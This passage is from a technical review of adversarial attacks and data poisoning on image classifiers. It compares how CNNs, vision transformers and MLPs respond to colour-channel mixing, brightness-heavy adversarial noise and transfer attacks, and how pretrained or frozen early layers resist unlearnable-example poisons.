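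The difference in robustness may not come from the architecture, either. Benz and colleagues used publicly available models, some of which had trained on more data than others, and say they could not rule out other factors. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a stricter 2021 comparison by Bai and colleagues, in which a transformer and a ResNet-50 matched in size, training settings and image augmentation were indistinguishable in their robustness to adversarial attack.

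The question is still open. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) again ranks transformers above most CNNs, based on which spatial frequencies each model relies on. It also finds that the best CNNs, such as EfficientNet, can match transformers, and it finds no correlation between robustness and the number of weights. None of these newer comparisons includes a plain fully connected network.

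### Mixing the colour channels

Changing the colours of a test image can fool a CNN without any search for its weak points. Kantipudi, Dubey and Chakraborty (2020), in *Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, replace each channel with a random mixture of all three. The new red channel is

$$R' = s\,\frac{\alpha_r R + \alpha_g G + \alpha_b B}{3} + b$$

where the weights $\alpha$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and $s$ and $b$ adjust the image's appearance. Green and blue get their own weights. Every pixel in an image gets the same treatment, so the shapes remain intact. With new weights for each image, average accuracy over 30 trials was as follows. The last column is for networks that had also trained on mixed images.

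| Dataset and network | Original colours | Mixed colours | Mixed colours, after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.58% | 75.92% | 90.89% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet56 | 91.44% | 77.58% | 88.92% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 92.72% | 56.46% | 88.67% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 42.55% | 14.07% | 33.82% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet101 | 59.19% | 26.72% | 51.84% |
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet121 | 62.52% | 31.09% | 55.49% |

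The CNNs had clearly come to depend on normal colours. Training on mixed colours removed most of this weakness, so it isn't inherent in convolution. CNNs also differ considerably in how vulnerable they are, as DenseNet121 lost about twice as much accuracy as the other two on CIFAR-10.

These changes are much larger than a poisoner's tint. On CIFAR-10, $s$ is 2 and $b$ is 0. If the weights add up to 2 for red and 1 for blue, a grey pixel of 100 becomes 133 in red and 67 in blue. Mixing adds this false tint and also makes the channels more alike, which removes real colour information.

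Kantipudi and colleagues also changed a single pixel at test time, but this lowered VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 93.58% to 92.81%. The one-pixel shortcut, which is planted in the training images, reduced the accuracy of several CNNs to below 20%. A cue that does little harm at test time can therefore do severe harm when planted in the training data, because the network learns to rely on it only during training.

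A non-exhaustive literature search found no test of channel mixing on fully connected networks. The results on Coloured MNIST show only that a change of colour can fool such a network when colour was a good predictor of the label in the training data. It is still unknown whether training on ordinary photographs makes a fully connected network as dependent on colour as a CNN.

Adversarial training against small pixel changes doesn't protect a network from large colour changes. *The Shape of Events* (2026) compared nine models on test images whose entire hue had been rotated, and the adversarially trained model lost the most accuracy. The paper suggests that adversarial training discourages the use of fine texture and so may leave the network more dependent on colour. Adversarial training does work against error-minimising noise, which has a far fainter tint.

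### Brightness in adversarial noise

Noise optimised by attackers consists mostly of changes in brightness. Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, attacked three CNNs on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, then converted the images to a format with one channel for brightness (Y) and two for colour (Cb and Cr). For VGG-16 under a weak one-step attack, the average distance between original and altered images was 6.30 in Y, 4.19 in Cb and 4.15 in Cr. Brightness changed more than either colour channel in every photograph, although red, green and blue changed by equal amounts.

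If the noise in red, green and blue were independent and equally strong, the three converted channels would have typical changes in the proportions 0.67, 0.62 and 0.66. The excess in Y therefore comes from the noise itself, which tends to push all three colours of a pixel in the same direction. The exact ratio is less certain because the measured distance doesn't seem to be proportional to the noise. When the bound on the noise quadruples, the distance in Y rises only from 6.30 to 8.51. *Perception Matters* (2020) found the same tendency in attacks on detectors of fake faces, where most changes in the two colour channels were close to zero.

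Pestana and colleagues also made an attack that keeps only the brightness part of each step. At a bound of about 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 255, it fooled VGG-16 on 95.9% of images, compared with 80.2% for ordinary PGD. For these trained networks, colour noise apparently wasted part of the allowed perturbation.

Error-minimising noise, by contrast, is mostly colour. Both kinds of noise come from CNNs, so convolution alone cannot determine whether the noise is mostly colour or brightness. The surrogate's training stage probably explains much of the difference, because test-time attackers use fully trained networks and the colour-heavy poisons come from networks early in training. However, the datasets and the attackers' objectives also differ.

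The finding also weakens the link between the dot example and real CNNs. In that example, the smallest change that fooled the network was a uniform shift in brightness. Adversarial noise against trained CNNs also mostly changes brightness, but the change varies from pixel to pixel. When Benz and colleagues removed fine detail from test images, CNNs lost accuracy faster than transformers, which suggests that CNNs rely more on it. Shift invariance may make a real CNN easier to fool, but apparently not by reducing each image to its average.

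### Transfer between architectures

Benz and colleagues also measured how well test-time noise transfers among CNNs, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, with a bound of 16. The share of images that each victim got wrong was as follows:

| Noise made on | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 9.3% | 13.8% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 100% | 48.8% | 31.7% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 33.9% | 100% | 32.0% |
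| ResNet-50 | 17.7% | 28.4% | 100% |

The first row follows from the networks' clean accuracy, and it matters because images a network already misclassifies count as successful attacks. Noise from ResNet-50 raised the transformer's errors by only about 8 points. Noise from the transformer raised the Mixer's errors by 35 points and ResNet-50's by about 25.

Despite its name, MLP-Mixer differs from a plain fully connected network because it cuts the image into patches and applies the same weights to each, as a vision transformer does. With 16 by 16 patches and three colour channels, each unit in its first layer has 768 weights, whereas a plain fully connected unit would need 150,528 for a 224 by 224 image. This layer is in effect a convolution with a large filter and a large stride, so it treats a uniform tint as a CNN does. Later layers alternate between processing each patch with shared weights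 and mixing information across patches. The mixing layers have separate weights for each position, so the network is not shift-invariant.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*, found a larger gap between Mixers and CNNs. Their attack exploits the tendency of self-attention to make the features of different patches more alike. With $z_i$ for the features of patch $i$ and $\bar z$ for their average, it tries to shrink

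$$r(z) = \sqrt{\sum_i \|z_i - \bar z\|^2}$$

in the transformer's middle layers, until the patches are hard to tell apart. It needs no labels. Noise made on the transformer ViT-L/16 fooled Mixer-B/16 on 64.6% of images and ResMLP, another patch-based network, on 67.2%. For ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, the figures were 37.3% and 30.9%.

Gao and colleagues credit the feed-forward layers that transformers and these MLP-type networks share. The choice of attack also matters. A standard attack on the same transformer fooled Mixer-B/16 and ResNet-50 almost equally often, at 35.1% and 35.0%, and another attack in the comparison fooled ResNet-50 more often than the Mixer. Even the larger gap is weak evidence about a plain fully connected network, which has no patches or shared weights.

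In recent tests, noise made on CNNs still usually transfers poorly to other types of network. Wu and Luo (2025), in *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, made noise on ResNet-50 with a bound of 8 and used only images that the target networks had classified correctly. A standard attack fooled the CNN DenseNet121 on 58.62% of images, but Mixer-B on 11.58%, ResMLP on 10.92% and ViT-B on 6.82%. In *NAT* (2025), noise made on VGG16 fooled CNNs 84.0% of the time on average, networks that combine convolution and attention 53.6%, and transformers 25.0%.

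These results resemble Liu and colleagues' report that CNN-made poison does not harm an MLP, but here too transfer depends partly on the method. Wu and Luo raised the success rate on Mixer-B to 30.16% by randomly swapping neighbouring values in some of the surrogate's feature maps. They attribute the gain to the swaps connecting distant parts of the image, as transformers and MLPs do. But shuffling values across the whole map, which connects distant parts more directly, reached only 18.46%. The two versions altered different layers and different shares of the feature maps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of connecting distant parts. Perhaps the random swaps instead help by keeping the noise from fitting one surrogate too closely.

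Transfer from transformers to CNNs can be much stronger than in the 2021 tests. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that noise made on the transformer Swin-T fooled VGG-16 on 90.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 85.2%. The rate for another transformer, ViT-B/16, was 85.4%, so this attack was about as effective against the two CNNs as against a transformer.

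Adversarially training the surrogate also makes its noise transfer better. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 CNNs and transformers and compared noise from a selection of them with noise from ordinary versions. Adversarially trained victims averaged 48.09% accuracy against noise from ordinary surrogates, but only 13.16% against noise from adversarially trained ones. The gap was smaller for ordinary victims, which averaged 32.88% and 26.58%. The advantage appeared both within each family and between CNNs and transformers, so an attacker can benefit without matching the victim's architecture.

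## What changes when the early layers are pretrained

Most of the networks compared so far started with random weights. Many people instead start with a network already trained on a large image collection such as ImageNet, which is called pretraining. They replace its last layer with one that has an output for each of their own classes, then continue training on their own images, which is called fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, they can let every weight change or freeze some layers, which keeps those layers' weights unchanged. If they freeze everything except the last layer, they train only a linear classifier on the outputs of the frozen layers.

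Freezing the pretrained filters helps to locate the weakness because it doesn't change the architecture. A frozen filter still adds up the colour channels and applies the same weights at every position, but it can't adapt to the noise. If convolution itself made CNNs vulnerable, freezing the filters would not reduce the vulnerability much.

### Frozen early blocks

ResNet-18 consists of a first convolutional layer, four blocks of further layers and a final classifier. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang and colleagues trained it on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with different blocks frozen at pretrained weights. Accuracy on clean test images was as follows:

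| Training images | Nothing frozen | Block 1 frozen | Blocks 1 and 2 frozen | Blocks 3 and 4 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40% | 95.21% | 90.54% | 93.42% |
| Error-minimising | 18.47% | 55.48% | 64.93% | 43.15% |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.25% | 29.38% | 45.76% | 24.83% |
| NTGA | 11.83% | 29.34% | 67.12% | 14.57% |
| Autoregressive | 13.91% | 33.61% | 79.27% | 12.41% |
| Linearly separable patches | 12.06% | 30.52% | 43.19% | 13.96% |

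Freezing the first two blocks reduces the share of above-chance accuracy lost to error-minimising noise from 90% to 32%. It reduces the share lost to autoregressive noise, the fine texture that a small filter can detect, from 95% to 14%. Freezing the last two blocks does not reduce the share lost to autoregressive noise.

The first column is not a fair baseline for the effect of freezing. Wang and colleagues describe it as training without pretrained parameters, and the same figures appear in their results for training from scratch. The other columns therefore differ from it in both starting weights and freezing. Those three columns all use pretrained weights, so the advantage of freezing early blocks over late ones is real, but it is unclear how much of the recovery comes from freezing. Even freezing only block 4 raised accuracy under error-minimising noise to 42.26%, which suggests that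 the pretrained weights alone account for some of the recovery.

### Loading weights and freezing them

An older experiment separates the two. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks Are Shortcuts*, the first version of their paper on linear separability, took a ResNet-152 that had been through pretraining on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. They either fine-tuned the whole network on poisoned CIFAR-10 or froze it and trained only a linear classifier on its outputs:

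| Training images | Whole network fine-tuned | Only the classifier trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Error-minimising | 21.6% | 94.0% |
| DeepConfuse | 17.6% | 94.1% |
| NTGA | 39.5% | 95.2% |
| Error-maximising | 37.3% | 87.6% |
| Linearly separable patches | 15.7% | 93.8% |

Here the pretrained weights gave nearly complete protection when frozen, but almost none when training could change them. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, also found that classifiers on a fixed network were "surprisingly robust" to error-minimising noise.

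A linear classifier on raw pixels can fit practically all photographs that contain error-minimising noise. The noise hardly misled the same kind of classifier when it was given the outputs of a frozen CNN instead of pixels.

*When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for fine-tuning without freezing. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 scored 61.82% after training on error-minimising noise and 84.10% after training on clean data. A ResNet-18 trained on the same noise from random weights scored 16.42%. VGG-11 scored 16.93% with random weights and 80.90% with pretrained ones. So in these tests, loading the pretrained weights was enough to undo most of the damage.

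It is hard to say why the two studies disagree. Yu and colleagues used a much deeper network and a different kind of pretraining. Li and colleagues fine-tuned with a low learning rate of 0.001, which may have kept the early filters close to their starting values. But the network as a whole changed a great deal, since fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 55 points. Hapuarachchi and Xiong's pretrained ResNet-50, at about 31%, was nearer to the older result. Pretrained weights evidently don't protect a network reliably if they can still change.

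Li and colleagues also froze one block at a time. Freezing block 1 or 2 raised accuracy for several poisons, while freezing block 3 or 4 lowered it, because only the early filters could then adapt, and they adapted to the noise. Wang and colleagues saw accuracy rise to 42.26% when they froze block 4, but they used a different baseline. Li and colleagues compare against a pretrained network with every layer free to change, which reached 61.82%, so 42% would be a drop.

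### Blocking the noise or learning the objects sooner

Pretrained filters could protect a network by not passing the noise to later layers. They could also make the objects so easy to recognise that the network no longer learns the noise faster.

Wang and colleagues argue for the first. In their view, early layers trained on ordinary photographs respond to the structure of natural images and suppress noise that lacks it. They call this semantic filtering. To test it, they compared a layer's features for an image with its features for the poisoned version. In a network trained from scratch on the poison, the two sets of features became less alike with depth. With frozen early blocks, their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) stayed above 0.98 in the first two blocks. A second measure was the size of the change relative to the original features,

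$$\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|}{\|\Phi(x)\|}$$

where $\Phi$ gives the features of image $x$ and $\delta$ is the noise. This grew from layer to layer in the network trained from scratch but stayed small in the pretrained one.

The similarity figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Changing every value of a mid-grey image by 8 shifts the image vector by only about 6% of its length, so the two versions are nearly identical before they enter the network. A similarity of 0.98 still allows a change about 20% as long as the original feature vector, if the change is at right angles to it. A classifier can use a small difference that is consistent within each class, and neither measure reflects that consistency. The comparison does show that training on the poison amplifies the noise and that frozen filters don't.

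Wang and colleagues also point out that photographs have most of their energy at low spatial frequencies, while the poisons are relatively stronger at middle and high ones. They conclude that filters tuned to photographs respond weakly to the noise. This fits the results with two frozen blocks for autoregressive noise, where accuracy recovered most, and for the coarse patches, where it recovered least. It doesn't fit a colour shift. A uniform tint has a frequency of zero, so it should pass through the filters even more easily than the patches, and accuracy should recover even less. But accuracy recovered more under error-minimising noise, which is often mostly tint, than under the patches.

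Edge detection may explain why pretrained filters block tints but let coarse patches through. A filter that detects edges has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, so its weights add up to nearly zero in each colour channel and a tint hardly changes its output. Coarse patches would still change its output because they have edges where they meet. If many pretrained filters work like this, they block tints because they ignore uniform colour, which is the opposite of favouring low frequencies. Adding up their weights in each channel would show how many do. The batch of noise may also have contained more fine pattern than the noise in *Going Grayscale*.

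Wang and colleagues changed the filters while keeping the architecture the same. During pretraining, they attached extra classifiers to the early layers, so that those layers had to tell the classes apart. Accuracy under error-minimising noise rose from 66.47% with the weakest version of this training to 80.57% with the strongest. However, early layers that distinguish objects better would help under either explanation.

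Li and colleagues favour the second explanation, that pretraining gives the network a head start in recognising the objects. The weights of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on data with error-minimising noise soon almost stopped changing, which is the intended effect of the noise. The weights of a pretrained network changed about as much as they did on clean data, and its training and test accuracy rose together, so it was still reducing the loss by learning something other than the noise.

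The pretraining dataset also mattered. Accuracy under error-minimising noise was 61.82% after pretraining on ImageNet, 48.58% after CIFAR-100 and 28.33% after SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Filters learned from house numbers are presumably less useful for classifying animals and vehicles. Without clean baselines for CIFAR-100 and SVHN, though, part of the difference could be accuracy that would be lost even without poisoning. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) similarly reports that classifiers appeared more resistant to poisoning when built on deeper feature extractors that had been trained for longer.

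Both explanations probably hold to some degree. Li and colleagues froze nothing, so a head start is the simpler explanation of their results. But a head start cannot explain why Yu and colleagues' network failed when its weights could change and succeeded when they were fixed, because the network had the same head start both times.

### Noise made for pretrained filters

Frozen filters resist noise that was made without using them. Yu and colleagues warned in 2021 that a poisoner who knows the pretrained model might defeat this protection, and Wang and colleagues' tests support the warning. They gave the surrogate the same pretrained weights as the victim and froze its first block while making the noise. A victim with its first two blocks frozen then scored only 28.19%. When the surrogate could change only its first two blocks, the noise was nearly useless and the victim scored 80.11%. Apparently,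 the poisoner has to make the noise using the same filters that the victim will use.

A defender rarely knows which weights those will be. When the victim had different pretrained weights, its accuracy rose to 45% or more. Wang and colleagues therefore designed Shallow Semantic Camouflage, which aims at early filters in general. It follows the error-minimising method but adds a penalty when the surrogate's early features for a poisoned image differ from those of a fixed reference network for the clean image. The penalty compares tables with the entries

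$$G_{ab} = \sum_p F_a(p)\,F_b(p)$$

where $F_a(p)$ is the value of feature channel $a$ at position $p$. An entry is large when two feature channels respond strongly at the same places. This is the meaning of "channel-level" in the paper's title. It refers to feature channels inside the network and has nothing to do with shifting red, green or blue.

In the published algorithm, the penalty affects only the surrogate's weights, and the noise still minimises only the classification loss. The method is therefore similar to freezing the surrogate's early layers, except that it keeps them close to natural features without fixing each weight. With an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 and frozen early layers, the method limited accuracy to 32.96%, compared with 65.19% for error-minimising noise. Against the strictest pretraining, accuracy still rose to 55.29%.

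Li and colleagues' counter-method, BAIT, targets the labels instead. It optimises noise for each class so that adding it to an image from another class makes the surrogate predict the noise's class. Noise that can override a frog's own features should remain useful to a network that already recognises frogs. A fully fine-tuned ResNet-18 scored 14.40%, close to guessing. It has the same convolutional architecture as before and equally good pretrained filters, so neither property guarantees resistance.

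### Slowing the early layers without pretraining

Early filters learned from clean images can also protect a network that is otherwise trained only on poisoned ones. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, noticed that a ResNet-18 trained on images with robust error-minimising noise improves on clean test images for about three epochs before its accuracy collapses. They then moved blocks from a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 into a new one, froze them and trained the rest on poisoned images. Transplanting the first two blocks helped more than transplanting the last two, because good late layers are of little use if the early layers pass the noise on to them.

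An exploiter has no clean CIFAR-10 network to take blocks from, so Dang and colleagues developed staged training, which tries to preserve what the early layers learn in the first few epochs. After each epoch, it measures how tightly the network's features cluster by class, since noise produces unusually tight clusters. If the measure passes a threshold, training returns to the previous epoch's weights and continues with lower learning rates in the early layers. Layer $i$ of $l$ keeps the fraction

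$$\alpha_i = 1-\frac{1}{1+e^{\,i/(\beta\tau)-l}}$$

of its normal rate, where $\tau$ counts the warnings and $\beta$ sets how far each one reaches. On CIFAR-10, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the algorithm stops counting after one warning. In a network of 20 layers, the first eight then learn at less than 2% of their normal rate, the tenth at half and the twelfth at 98%. In effect, the method freezes the first half of the network.

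Staged training raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 19.93% to 58.63% under error-minimising noise, from 18.43% to 82.11% under autoregressive noise and from 13.67% to 42.73% under linearly separable patches. The three poisons rank in the same order as with frozen pretrained blocks, and the accuracies are surprisingly close. Robust error-minimising noise is the exception, with 82.11% under staged training and 45.76% with frozen blocks. On clean data, staged training lowered accuracy from 92.41% to 82.43% for ResNet-18 and from 95.04% to 59.02% for DenseNet-121.

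Under error-minimising noise, random colour changes and occasional grayscale conversion gave 60.03% accuracy without staged training and 80.18% with it. A final round of fine-tuning raised accuracy to 87.05%. Slowing the early layers therefore leaves considerable damage that colour augmentation can still remove.

### What freezing implies about architecture

A CNN can lose most of its above-chance accuracy to a poison if its first filters can adapt to the noise, but very little if they cannot. Channel dependence and weight sharing are the same in both cases, so they cannot cause the weakness on their own. They may still make it easier for early filters to learn a tint from poisoned images, but the evidence does not settle this.

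Wang and colleagues tested only CNNs, as did Dang and colleagues. Li and colleagues included three pretrained vision transformers and found them more resistant than the CNNs to noise made with ResNet-18. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 90% with one of the poisons. Li and colleagues credit richer pretraining rather than self-attention, which is plausible because error-minimising noise badly harmed the two small transformers in the one-pixel study despite their self-attention.

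None of the three studies includes a fully connected network. A fair comparison would need an MLP with pretrained early layers as well as one trained from scratch. Pretraining only the CNN or only the MLP would mix the effect of architecture with the effect of pretraining, which is evidently large enough to hide it.
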